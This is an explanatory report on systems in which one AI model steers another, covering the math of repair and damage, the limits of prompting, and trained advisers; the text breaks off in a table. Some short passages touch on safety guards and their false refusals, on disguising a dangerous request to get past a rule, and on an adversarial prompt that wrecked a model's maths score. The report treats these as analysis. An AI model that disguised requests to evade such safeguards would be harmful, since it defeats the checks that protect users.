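# When one model steers another: whose limitations cap the result

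## How one model can steer another, and what can limit the pair

Large language models are programs that continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Many AI products now run two models on one request. One, which this report calls the target, does the main work of producing an answer, a program or a picture. The other, the steerer, shapes the result by rewording the request, giving advice, criticising a draft, picking among several drafts or blocking one.

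Companies can save money by pairing a large model with a small one, because the large model costs more to run and can be used only for the hard decisions. Sometimes the target belongs to another company, which sells access to it but doesn't let customers change the weights. Researchers call a model frozen when its weights stay the same while another model steers it. Anyone who wants better results from a pair has to work out which model to improve. It helps little to improve an adviser whose target can't follow its advice, or a target whose good answers are rejected by a guard.

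### Where steering acts

A prompter acts before the target starts. In OpenAI's image tool, the main chat model (GPT-5.5, for example) automatically revises the user's request for a picture, and developers can read the revised version afterwards. An adviser also acts before the output, but often partway through a long job. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes pairing two Claude models so that a cheaper one, Sonnet or Haiku, carries out the whole task and turns to the more capable Opus when it gets stuck. Opus sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but writes nothing that the user sees.

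A critic model reviews one attempt before the main model makes the next. Copilot, the coding assistant from the software platform GitHub, has a critic called the rubber duck agent, named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a rubber duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main model gives its plan or code to a model from a different family, which looks for flaws. The main model then decides what to do about them. The critic can read the project's files but can't edit them.

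A rewriter has more power than that, because its version is the one that reaches the user. In Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that compiles reports, a GPT model writes the draft and Claude then improves its structure, completeness and citations. Microsoft calls this feature Critique, but "rewriter" fits better because Claude improves the report itself.

A guard reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's Fable models have automated checks on every request and on the files and search results the models read. The checks can also stop an answer partway through. Most requests they stop go to a less capable Opus model instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks also catch some harmless requests, an error known as false refusal.

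Scorers compare several attempts at the same task. In the code editor Cursor, a user can set several agents (models that act on their own, for instance by editing files) to work on one problem. Once they have all finished, a judge picks a winner and explains the choice. The scorer may be an ordinary language model instructed to check the work, or a reward model, which developers train to give each answer a number as a proxy for its true quality. Anthropic's researchers have experimented with both, according to a passage in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*. No scorer can do better than pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of being right, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of including a right one, but the scorer still has to identify it.

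Teachers steer earlier, during training. For example, the developers of a news app that summarises articles on the phone itself might have a large model summarise thousands of articles, then train a small model to imitate the results. The large model is no longer involved when people use the app. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, gets a score for each, and the training procedure shifts its weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If a reward model gives the scores, it is also a teacher. Developers can also train the steerer instead, scoring its advice by how well a frozen target does after reading it.

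### The pair as a single system

From outside, two models in a row behave like one model with its own probabilities. Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *EXECTUNE*, write them down for a guide model that sends a strategy to a fixed core model, and the same formula covers any prompter or adviser:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π_steer(z | x) · π_target(y | x, z)

Here x is the request, z is the steerer's message, y is the final output, and π(y | x) is the probability that the pair answers x with y. For each message the steerer might send, we multiply the chance that the steerer sends it by the chance that the target produces y after reading both the request and the message. The sum of these products over all possible messages is π(y | x).

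Suppose an adviser gives a sound hint on a maths problem 60% of the time and a misleading one 40% of the time. The target solves the problem 90% of the time after a sound hint and 30% of the time after a misleading one, so the pair succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. If the adviser always gave a sound hint, the success rate would rise only to 90%, because the target would still fail 10% of the time. If the target instead always succeeded after a sound hint and the adviser stayed the same, the rate would be 72%. With these numbers, improving the adviser helps more, but it's easy to pick others where improving the target does.

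The sum is a weighted average of the target's chances of producing y under different messages. So the pair can't be more likely to produce y than the target is with the single best message, and if no message gives y any chance, no steerer can get the target to produce it.

With a rewriter the order flips. The target writes a draft d, and the steerer writes the final text:

π(y | x) = Σ_d π_target(d | x) · π_steer(y | x, d)

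The steerer must now be able to write y, which is a drawback if it is the weaker model. A critic adds a third factor, because the target writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the target writes again. Scorers and guards only pass or block the target's output, and the only text they can add is a refusal. A teacher is no longer part of the formula once training ends, but its influence remains in the target's weights.

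### Four places for a cap

A cap is a limit on the quality or alignment of the pair's output that remains until someone improves a particular part. It can occur in four places.

One limit is **what the steerer can recognise or say**. An adviser can't pass on a method it doesn't have, and a scorer can't favour right answers that it can't tell from wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the target is right half the time and retries until an answer is accepted. Of every 100 attempts, the checker would accept 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* gives the general rule that, with unlimited retries, accuracy converges to the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

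More retries don't help with the remaining quarter. The rule in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) assumes only that the target has some chance of answering correctly.

Another limit is **what the steerer tends to favour**. For the image generator DALL-E 3, a language model adds text to each prompt before the image model receives it. According to Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, the goal is more diverse and higher-quality images that keep to the user's intent. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may therefore get one partly shaped by that goal, even though the image model only followed the prompt it received. A better image model won't remove this tendency, which pushes all the pictures in the same direction, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pictures.

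The pair is also limited by **what the target can produce at all**. A model trained on almost no Welsh won't write good Welsh just because an adviser tells it to. A grammar and a dictionary in the prompt might help somewhat, so this limit isn't always easy to locate. Coverage is how much probability the target already gives to good answers. A teacher can raise it by changing the target's weights, but someone steering a frozen model has to work with the coverage it already has.

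The last limit is **what passes between the two models**. In Anthropic's adviser pairing, the adviser reads the whole conversation and reasons about it, but the system drops that reasoning before returning the advice. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*. The working model also can't attach a question when it calls for advice, so the server sends only the transcript. Even good advice can fail if it is too terse or assumes a skill that the target lacks. The probability that the target can follow the steerer's plan successfully is called executability.

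Accuracy and alignment can have different limits. Alignment here means how well the output fits what people want, including being honest and harmless. In DALL-E 3, the image model limits how well a face comes out, while the prompt rewriter strongly influences whose face it is. In a starker case, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research", because requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology go to Opus 5 instead. The guard limits the pair's usefulness by design. Its ability to recognize dangerous requests also limits the pair's safety, and a stronger target behind the same guard would give better answers to the ones it misses.

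Accuracy and alignment can also diverge because they are checked differently. Accuracy often has an outside check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many alignment questions have no answer key, so the steerer's own judgement becomes the standard. Its bias then won't show up as an error, because the score is biased in the same way.

### Repairs against damage

Steering makes some wrong outputs right and some right outputs wrong, and a single before-and-after figure hides how much of each took place. Let a be the accuracy of the target alone. Let h be the repair rate, the share of wrong outputs that steering makes right, and m the damage rate, the share of right outputs that steering makes wrong. Wrong outputs make up 1 − a of the total, so repairs add (1 − a)h. Right outputs make up a, so damage takes away a·m. Hence:

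new accuracy = a + (1 − a)h − a·m

The same steerer can help one target and harm another. For example, a steerer with h = 0.2 and m = 0.1 repairs 20% of a target's wrong answers and damages 10% of its right ones. If the target gets 50 of 100 questions right, the steerer repairs 10 answers and damages 5, so the score rises to 55. If the target gets 90 right, only 10 answers need repair. The steerer repairs 2 and damages 9, so the score falls to 83.

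*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for models that revise their own answers. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) stresses that the formula is exact accounting, not an empirical model. It always holds for a set of outputs that someone has marked right or wrong both before and after revision. Predicting results is harder because the rates belong to a particular pair on a particular task. A target with 90% accuracy will probably make different mistakes from one with 50% and respond differently to the same advice. The example keeps h and m equal only to isolate the effect of a.

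Steering raises accuracy when (1 − a)h is greater than a·m, or equivalently when h/m is greater than a/(1 − a). The fraction a/(1 − a) is 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, as Reitich points out, even a steerer that repaired every mistake would do net harm if it damaged more than one right answer in 19. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy, h/(h + m), which is two thirds in the example. The system in *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition by revising a draft only if the predicted share of missing or wrong content reaches m/(h + m), which is one third in the example. *HalluPrism* (2026) adds that when a target is right more than half the time, cutting the damage rate by a point improves accuracy more than raising the repair rate by a point, because there are more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

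Repeating the treatment doesn't get around this. If the rates hold steady, the target that started at 50% rises to 55%, 58.5% and 61%, while the one that started at 90% falls to 83%, 78% and 75%. Both approach two thirds, the break-even accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this limit for repeated self-correction in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and show that it depends on the two rates and not on the starting accuracy. Steady rates are a strong assumption, though, because the first round may fix the easy mistakes and leave the harder ones.

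Each rate is a product of two others. A critic repairs a wrong answer only if it flags the answer and the target then fixes it, so h is the detection rate times the fix rate. The pair damages a correct answer only if the critic wrongly flags it and the target then revises it into a wrong one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the balance between repair and damage in these terms, which help identify what limits the pair. If the critic flags 40% of wrong answers and the target fixes half of those, h is 0.2. If the critic flagged every wrong answer and the fix rate stayed the same, h would be 0.5. Raising it further would require a target that is better at fixing answers or a critic that gives more informative comments.

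The same calculation works for any yes-or-no property, and a can differ greatly from one property to the next. For example, a target might be right on 50% of hard questions and harmless in 99% of its answers. A rewriter with the rates above lifts its accuracy to 55%. If the rewriter also makes 20% of the harmful answers harmless and 1% of the harmless ones harmful, the harmful share rises from 1% to about 1.8%. The pair is then more accurate than the target alone but less safe. To keep the harmful share from rising, the rewriter could make no more than about one in 500 harmless answers harmful.

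## What the best possible prompt can and cannot change in a fixed model

A prompter with unlimited skill and time could try every possible prompt on a frozen target and keep the best one. If the pair still failed at a task, a more skilful prompter wouldn't help. The limit would lie in the target, or in how much the prompter knew about what the user wanted.

### Outputs within reach

The question comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far a control signal can push a machine, such as a plane on autopilot. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *What's the Magic Word?*. They put different prompts in front of a fixed piece of text and studied which outputs could follow. An output is reachable if at least one prompt leads to it. The model always picked its most likely next token, so each prompt led to exactly one output. Otherwise every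 output would count as reachable, since a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability.

The experiments used short passages from Wikipedia and prompts of up to ten tokens. Search algorithms found a prompt that produced the real next token for more than 97% of 5,000 passages. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that a model already rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the target could be any token in the vocabulary, the success rate fell to 46% for the model Falcon-7b, but prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

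These percentages are minimums because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 (2^16) tokens, so there are 2^160 possible ten-token prompts, or about 10^48. The results also concern only a single output token, and making a model output "yes" doesn't give it the ability to check a proof.

Proving that no prompt can produce a given output is harder. Bhargava and colleagues did so for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer (the standard design for language models) in which each token's representation takes in information from other tokens. The layer's output mixes a contribution from the prompt with one from the fixed text. Let r be the size of the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part, and each prompt token can cancel at most γ, an amount that depends mainly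 on the layer's weights and the text. A prompt of k tokens therefore can't produce the desired output if r > kγ. A real model stacks many such layers, and the proof doesn't extend to the whole stack.

### Tasks that no text prompt can unlock

A whole task requires more than a single token. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies hard prompts, meaning prompts made of ordinary text. It defines a task as a finite list of questions with their right answers. The same prompt must be used for every question, because otherwise the prompter could write each answer into its prompt for the target to copy.

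If the target assigns probability p to a right answer, its loss on that question is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is one half. A prompt solves the task if the average loss stays below a chosen threshold. The prompt's length may be polynomial in the length of the longest answer, meaning that it may grow as some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

Yu and colleagues proved that no transformer can solve every task in this way, however good the prompt. Their proof needs only two questions of equal length. The correct answers start with the same long passage and differ only in the last token, A for one question and B for the other. When the model predicts that token, it has read the prompt, the question and the passage, but only the question indicates which token is right.

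Any given model's attention scores are bounded, so no token's weight can exceed a fixed multiple of another's. As the prompt and the passage grow, the question makes up less and less of the text, and its influence shrinks towards zero. The model then gives A almost the same probability p in both cases, which leaves at most about 1 − p for B. The lowest average loss it can reach is about 0.69, when A and B each get probability one half. This is above the proof's threshold of 0.60, so the model fails. The argument also covers short prompts. There are only finitely many of them, and each works for only finitely many passages, so there is some longer passage for which none of them works.

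But the fixed multiple can be enormous. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so if the scores ranged from −10 to 10, one token could outweigh another by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. A question could therefore keep its influence through a very long text. The theorem guarantees eventual failure but doesn't specify the length at which a particular model fails.

In theory, prompts that aren't made of words can do more. A model converts each token of text into a fixed vector (a list of numbers). A soft prompt consists of vectors that needn't match any token, and a developer with access to the model's internals finds good ones by training. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a single transformer that can closely approximate any function in a broad class (those whose output never changes too abruptly with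 the input), given the right soft prompt for that function. They round off the inputs and outputs so that only finitely many functions remain, number these functions, and construct a transformer that contains them all and uses the prompt as the number of the function to run.

In this construction the target already has every ability, and the prompt only selects one. Yu and colleagues prove something similar for text. For a suitable list of questions and a maximum answer length, one can build a transformer that gives any chosen set of answers when it receives the right text prompt.

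These positive results don't conflict with the impossibility proof, because they limit the length of the answers and the proof relies on answers that grow without limit. Soft prompts also aren't restricted to a finite vocabulary. Some other positive results allow longer outputs but use a transformer designed for the purpose, such as one that can imitate any computer program. They show that someone could build a highly promptable model, but they don't show that a model trained on web text is one.

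For a given one-layer transformer, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* constructs simple datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make the model reproduce. Text prompts fail on those datasets too, because a soft prompt can also consist of the vectors of ordinary words.

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested four trained models with up to 8 billion weights. They set a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, then searched for a prompt that would bring the model's next-token probabilities close to those targets. Soft prompts generally got closer than text prompts, but neither kind got close to some targets. The hardest targets were between near-certainty about one token and an even spread over all of them. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training isn't the cause. Targets copied from a language model's own output were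 easier to match, even when they came from a different model. This is encouraging for prompters, who rarely want arbitrary probabilities.

### Short prompts, long prompts and hints

A prompt's effect also depends on its length. Yu and colleagues first consider prompts that grow more slowly than the answer, for example as its square root. Such a prompt hardly changes the average loss per token once the answer is long enough. By the thousandth token of an answer, a ten-token prompt is only about 1% of the model's input. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers, so most long answers can't have a prompt of their own.

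Short prompts can still be useful despite both arguments. Most possible answers are gibberish that nobody wants. Also, lowering the loss by just 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens lowers the total loss by 10, which makes the whole answer about 22,000 times more likely. A short instruction could achieve this by getting the model to start with the right method.

When a prompt is much longer than the answer, the question instead has little effect on the output. The model responds almost identically to two questions with the same length and the same last token. If N such questions all have different correct answers, the average loss is at least about ln N, which is no better than picking one of the N answers at random. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's avoid both problems, but only for some transformers and tasks.

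Yu and colleagues illustrated these results with 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The short prompt was "Please provide a strict proof step by step". The medium prompt was a hint made from the problem's solution. It was about a tenth as long as the solution and gave the main idea but not the key steps. The long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table gives the number of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

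| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

With the short instruction, the models solved no extra problems, although they often made their first mistake later. The single hint helped most, but probably not mainly because it was short. Its writer had seen the solution, so the hint gave the models knowledge they might have lacked. The long prompt included the right hint among 89 irrelevant ones, and each model solved 7 to 16 fewer problems with it than with the single hint. In one case, a model tried to solve a problem about logarithms using a counting method from another problem's hint. Still, every model solved at least 18 more problems with the long prompt than with no prompt, so the models hadn't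 lost track of the questions.

The result in this experiment also depended heavily on the target model. All four models received the same hints, yet Qwen-7B solved half as many problems as GPT-OSS-120B. Ten attempts per problem raised Qwen-7B's score only from 42 to 49. For most of the 41 problems it still failed, it would need either a more detailed hint or more skill at carrying one out.

### Finding the best prompt

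Unlike an ideal prompter, a real one can't try every prompt, so it has to search for a good one. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best text prompt of polynomial length is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. Most computer scientists believe no fast method solves every case of such a problem, though nobody has proved it.

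The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Yu and colleagues convert each puzzle into a small transformer with one token for every variable and every condition. The prompt lists the variables that are true. The right answer is the list of conditions in order, and the transformer gives the next condition a high probability only if the prompt's values satisfy the current one. The full answer reaches a probability of one half only if the values satisfy every condition. Anyone with a fast way to find such prompts could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, apart from two trivial cases that can be checked separately. The proof needs only a task with a single question.

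NP-hardness limits the prompter rather than the target, since an ideal prompter with unlimited time would still find the best prompt. It is also a worst-case result. Yu and colleagues construct transformers that encode logic puzzles, but a commercial model asked to summarise a contract may be easy to prompt well. (Cryptographic limits on filters rest on a stronger assumption, that randomly generated cases are hard as well.) A practical prompter also doesn't need the best prompt. It can try candidates on examples, keep whatever works and stop when the results are good enough. Yu and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to methods that settle for a prompt that small changes can't improve.

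Checking that a prompt works is easy, but no fast method can confirm in every case that a better one doesn't exist, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. When a prompter stops making progress, its developers may therefore be unable to tell whether the search has failed or the target has reached its limit, and so which model to improve. Testing a second prompter or a second target can provide evidence, but not proof.

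A prompt that works on the examples may also fail on new questions. Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for a general guarantee grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. By their formula, with a vocabulary the size of Falcon's, it takes about 96,000 examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that a ten-token prompt's success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of its rate on the examples. The guarantee covers every possible prompt, including the one that happens to fit the examples best by luck. A developer who chooses a prompt first and then tests it on new questions needs far fewer examples.

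### What rewriting can't add

So far the prompter has known which answers are right, but in a real product it has only the user's request. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a process in which a user with a task in mind writes a request, a rewriter turns the request into a new prompt, and a solver produces the answer from that prompt. The rewriter and the solver may be two models or two functions of one model.

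Suppose half the people who ask an image tool for "a bat" want the animal and half want a baseball bat. The rewriter can give the image model much more detail by expanding the request into a description of a fruit bat at dusk. But the image will still be wrong for half the users, because nothing in the request indicates which bat they meant.

The general rule is the data processing inequality:

I(task; rewritten prompt) ≤ I(task; request)

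Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking out one of 1,024 equally likely tasks takes 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024). The inequality holds because the rewriter learns about the task only through the request, so it can preserve or lose information about the task but can't add any.

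Missing information leads to mistakes, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum rate. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely tasks and 4 bits about the task get through to the solver. Then 6 bits of uncertainty remain. Now imagine that the solver guesses the task and someone fills in what is still missing. One bit is enough to tell the solver whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, naming the true task takes at most 10 more bits. With an error rate e, the total is at most 1 + 10e bits, and this has to cover the missing 6. So e is at least 0.5. In general, with K equally likely tasks and B bits getting through:

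error rate ≥ 1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K

For this example, the minimum error rate is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. A message that names the right task half the time and a random wrong one the other half carries almost exactly 4 bits, so the minimum can't be much higher. But other 4-bit messages lead to far more errors. If the request only reveals which of 16 equal groups the task belongs to, 64 candidates remain and the solver guesses wrong about 98% of the time.

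A wrong guess about the task doesn't always spoil the answer. If a user asks how to get to Cambridge, the answer can cover both the English city and the one in Massachusetts. Mguni and colleagues therefore assume that no single response suits two of the tasks well. They measure loss by comparing the ideal probabilities p for the possible outputs with the system's probabilities q:

loss = Σ p · ln(p/q)

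The loss is measured in nats and is zero only when the two match. Suppose a wrong guess gives a loss of at least 0.5 nats and these 1,024 tasks make up a fifth of all requests. The average loss is then at least 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 nats, however good the solver is.

Such a floor can be small in practice. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's pain has a true severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Each score covers a range of 0.1, so the best estimate is the middle of that range. If the right strength of treatment varies around the true severity with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss that no improvement in the model can remove is about 0.04 nats, which a doctor might never notice.

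The Fano-style bound is also easy to satisfy, because text can carry plenty of information. Ten tokens from Falcon's vocabulary could carry up to 160 bits. Even if each token carried one bit about the task, ten could pick out one task in 1,024. The bound matters when the user leaves out information about the task or the rewriter drops it. As Mguni and colleagues point out, a longer prompt doesn't help unless the added text reveals more about the task. They prove an error floor only for some families of tasks.

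A system can also get information from elsewhere. A rewriter with access to the user's earlier messages may know that they coach a baseball team. The inequality still holds, but its right-hand side must now include those messages as well as the request. A prompter can also ask the user, "the animal or the baseball kind?" The answer supplies the missing bit, which rewriting the request, however skilfully, would not have done.

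The data processing inequality limits only how much information the prompt can carry about what the user wants. A steerer can still add facts or methods from its own training, as trained advisers do. A rewriter can't work out which illness a patient forgot to mention, but it can add the standard dose of a drug the patient did name. If the target didn't know that dose, its answer may improve a great deal, even though the prompt contains no more information about what the patient wants. Likewise, the hints helped so much on the competition problems because they gave a method to models that could already read the questions.

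### When a rule excludes the right answer

Even with a perfect understanding of the task, a system can fail to give the answer the user needs, because developers sometimes forbid it. Mguni and colleagues represent a safety rule as a set of permitted outputs. If the ideal output lies outside the set, the system's loss can't fall below the distance between that output and the nearest permitted one.

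Their example is a medical system that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care. Suppose the right figure is 0.6, but a cautious policy prevents the system from going above 0.3. The best it can do is to answer 0.3, and the loss is then:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.416 − 0.224 ≈ 0.19 nats

If a tenth of all cases have at least this loss, the average over all cases is at least 0.019 nats. Neither more training data nor a stronger solver that follows the same rule will reduce it. Real systems also refuse requests or leave out details, and the same reasoning applies if one can describe the permitted outputs.

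The prompter may still have some influence, because the permitted set can depend on the prompt. For example, the policy might allow high estimates only when the prompt includes test results, so a prompter could legitimately lift the restriction by adding the patient's results. But someone could also change the prompt to disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one. The loss measures distance from what the user wants, so the rule is meant to keep the loss high when the request is harmful, and a prompter that lowers the loss in that case makes the pair less safe.

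## Small models trained to advise larger ones

Developers can have a model search for one good prompt to use for every request, or they can train a small model to write new advice for each one. Neither method changes the target model's weights, so these experiments show how much a prompter can add when it is weaker than its target.

### Searching for one fixed prompt

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OPRO, a method in which a language model searches for prompts by trial and error. The searching model receives a list of earlier prompts and their scores, along with a few sample problems, and proposes up to eight new prompts. The target model tries these on training problems, and the new prompts and their scores are added to the list for the next round.

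On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with the prompt "Let's think step by step". With the best prompt that OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it solved 80.2%. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried four models as the searcher. GPT-4, probably the most capable of them, found a prompt that reached only 74.5%, while a version of PaLM 2-L without instruction training found "Break this down", which reached 79.9%. So a more capable searcher didn't find a better prompt here, perhaps because the PaLM searchers were similar to PaLM 2-L.

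Small models did much worse. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) used the same model as both searcher and target. Mistral 7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B all produced prompts that scored lower than "Let's think step by step". LLaMA-2-70B's final prompt, "The correlation is present", scored 28%, compared with 39% for "Let's think step by step". But the same phrase raised the score of the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, from 24% to 30%.

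Because each model played both roles, it's unclear from these scores which role was at fault. In another run, LLaMA-2-13B remained the searcher but Gemini-Pro tested its prompts, and accuracy rose by only 5%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the small searcher couldn't use better feedback. The wording of the searcher's own instructions also mattered. Across four versions, the prompts LLaMA-2-13B found scored from 10% to 31%.

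*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the searcher a record of what the target did, including its reasoning and any error messages, as well as a score. The searcher uses this record to rewrite the prompt to address what went wrong. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one problem, unless another prompt makes it redundant, so the search doesn't just keep refining one prompt that did well early.

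When GPT-4.1 mini searched for its own prompts, its average score over six benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that the smaller Qwen3-8B had found for its own use gave GPT-4.1 mini about three quarters of that gain, raising its average to 62.0. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, Qwen's prompts raised the score by 27.7 points, compared with 31.0 for GPT-4.1 mini's own prompts. On the AIME competition problems, they raised it by only 3.3 points, compared with 10.0. The HotpotQA prompt explains how the system works, for example that a second search should look for what the first one missed, and any target model can use that information. A maths prompt may depend more on how a particular model behaves.

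A bad prompt can also lower a model's score more than a good one raises it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues reversed the goal and searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 mini fail. They found that an ordinary instruction with some trivia about honey and dolphins mixed in cut the model's AIME score from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

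### Advice for each request

A fixed prompt can't respond to the details of a request, so *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains small open models to write advice for each request. In the two-step design, the adviser reads the request and writes advice, and the target answers after reading both. In the three-step design, the target makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the target revises. The three-step design worked better on complex tasks, since judging an attempt is easier than foreseeing every mistake, but it needs twice as many calls to the target. *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a small controller to break long tasks into steps for a larger model. That controller first had to learn from an expert's examples, which *How to Train Your Advisor* doesn't use.

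The adviser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on the target's output. For each training problem it writes several pieces of advice, and the target answers once after each. A procedure called GRPO then compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight pieces of advice lead to a right answer, worth 1, and six lead to a wrong one, worth 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful pieces get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, and training makes advice with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight succeed or all fail, the adviser learns nothing from that problem. The target limits what the adviser can learn, because sound advice that the target can't use gets no reward.

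One task gives the target a person's tax details and the full filing instructions, and asks for the amount owed or refunded. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone and 52.0% with an untrained adviser in the three-step design, so the adviser must have turned at least 19% of the right answers into wrong ones. After training, the pair got 76.8% right, compared with 58.4% for GEPA's best fixed prompt.

The same adviser, without further training, raised the stronger GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, which means it corrected at least 56% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers. But the test had only 25 tax returns, so each counts for four percentage points and the whole gain is between four and five returns. The scores aren't multiples of four, so they are probably averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make the sample larger. The abstract's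 figure of 27.4% is the relative improvement (85.6 is 27.4% more than 67.2). The conference's listing for *How to Train Your Advisor* instead gives 71%, for the older GPT-5.

Another task is translating Kalamang, a New Guinea language with very little written material, into English. The score measures how closely the characters match a reference translation, and a human expert gets 51.6. On 50 test sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone, 33.2 with an untrained adviser and 45.8 with a trained one. The same trained adviser raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues explain that GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the adviser supplied to GPT-4o mini.

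The software task was to fix faults in a Python library in fewer steps, with advice after every five. A successful fix scored between 0.5 and 1, depending on speed, and a failure scored 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2% of 49 test issues in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained adviser, it averaged 13.7 steps but fixed only 52.6%. With a trained adviser, it averaged 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2%. Before training, the adviser wrote long plans that guessed at the cause of the fault. After training, in one example, it just recommended a command to search the files for the relevant word.

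With the same adviser, Gemini 3 Pro took 26.3 steps instead of 31.7, or 17% fewer. The abstract gives a 24.6% reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average fell from 19.1 steps to 14.4.

**Hidden preferences.** Asawa and colleagues also tested whether an adviser could learn what particular people like. Each request named one of five users and asked for a review of a book or film. Every user had a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words, which no prompt ever mentioned. The reward was:

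reward = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

Before training, the adviser made up users' preferences. For a user who wanted 10-word reviews, it said the user liked detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words, and the adviser and larger model together earned an average reward of 0.94. A 20-word review for the same user would earn 0.5. In a similar test with reading levels, 99.6% of reviews matched the user's preference. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, barely helped on either test, and the trained adviser also beat a prompt that listed every user's preferences. With GPT-5 as the larger model, scores on these personal tasks rose from between 0.4 and 0.6 to at least 0.85.

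This is consistent with the rule that rewriting can't add information about what the user wants, because the request already contained the user's name and the adviser had learned from the rewards what each name implied.

### Moving an adviser to another target

Training the adviser on 200 problems, with 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per problem in each pass, requires 32,000 answers from the target model. To reduce the cost, Asawa and colleagues train with a cheap target and switch to a better one afterwards.

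Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. They stop an agent at a random point in a task, have a 4-billion-weight adviser (Qwen3-4B) write 16 pieces of advice, and reward each piece according to whether the agent eventually succeeds. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. Asawa and colleagues had tried a similar arrangement and found that strong models rarely asked for advice. The main test, MuSiQue, has questions that require combining evidence from several passages. The table compares MuSiQue with tax and Kalamang, and marks the target used in training with an asterisk.

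| Task | Target | Alone | With trained adviser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | GPT-4.1 mini* | 64.8 | 76.8 | 12.0 |
| Tax | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 | 18.4 |
| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini* | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
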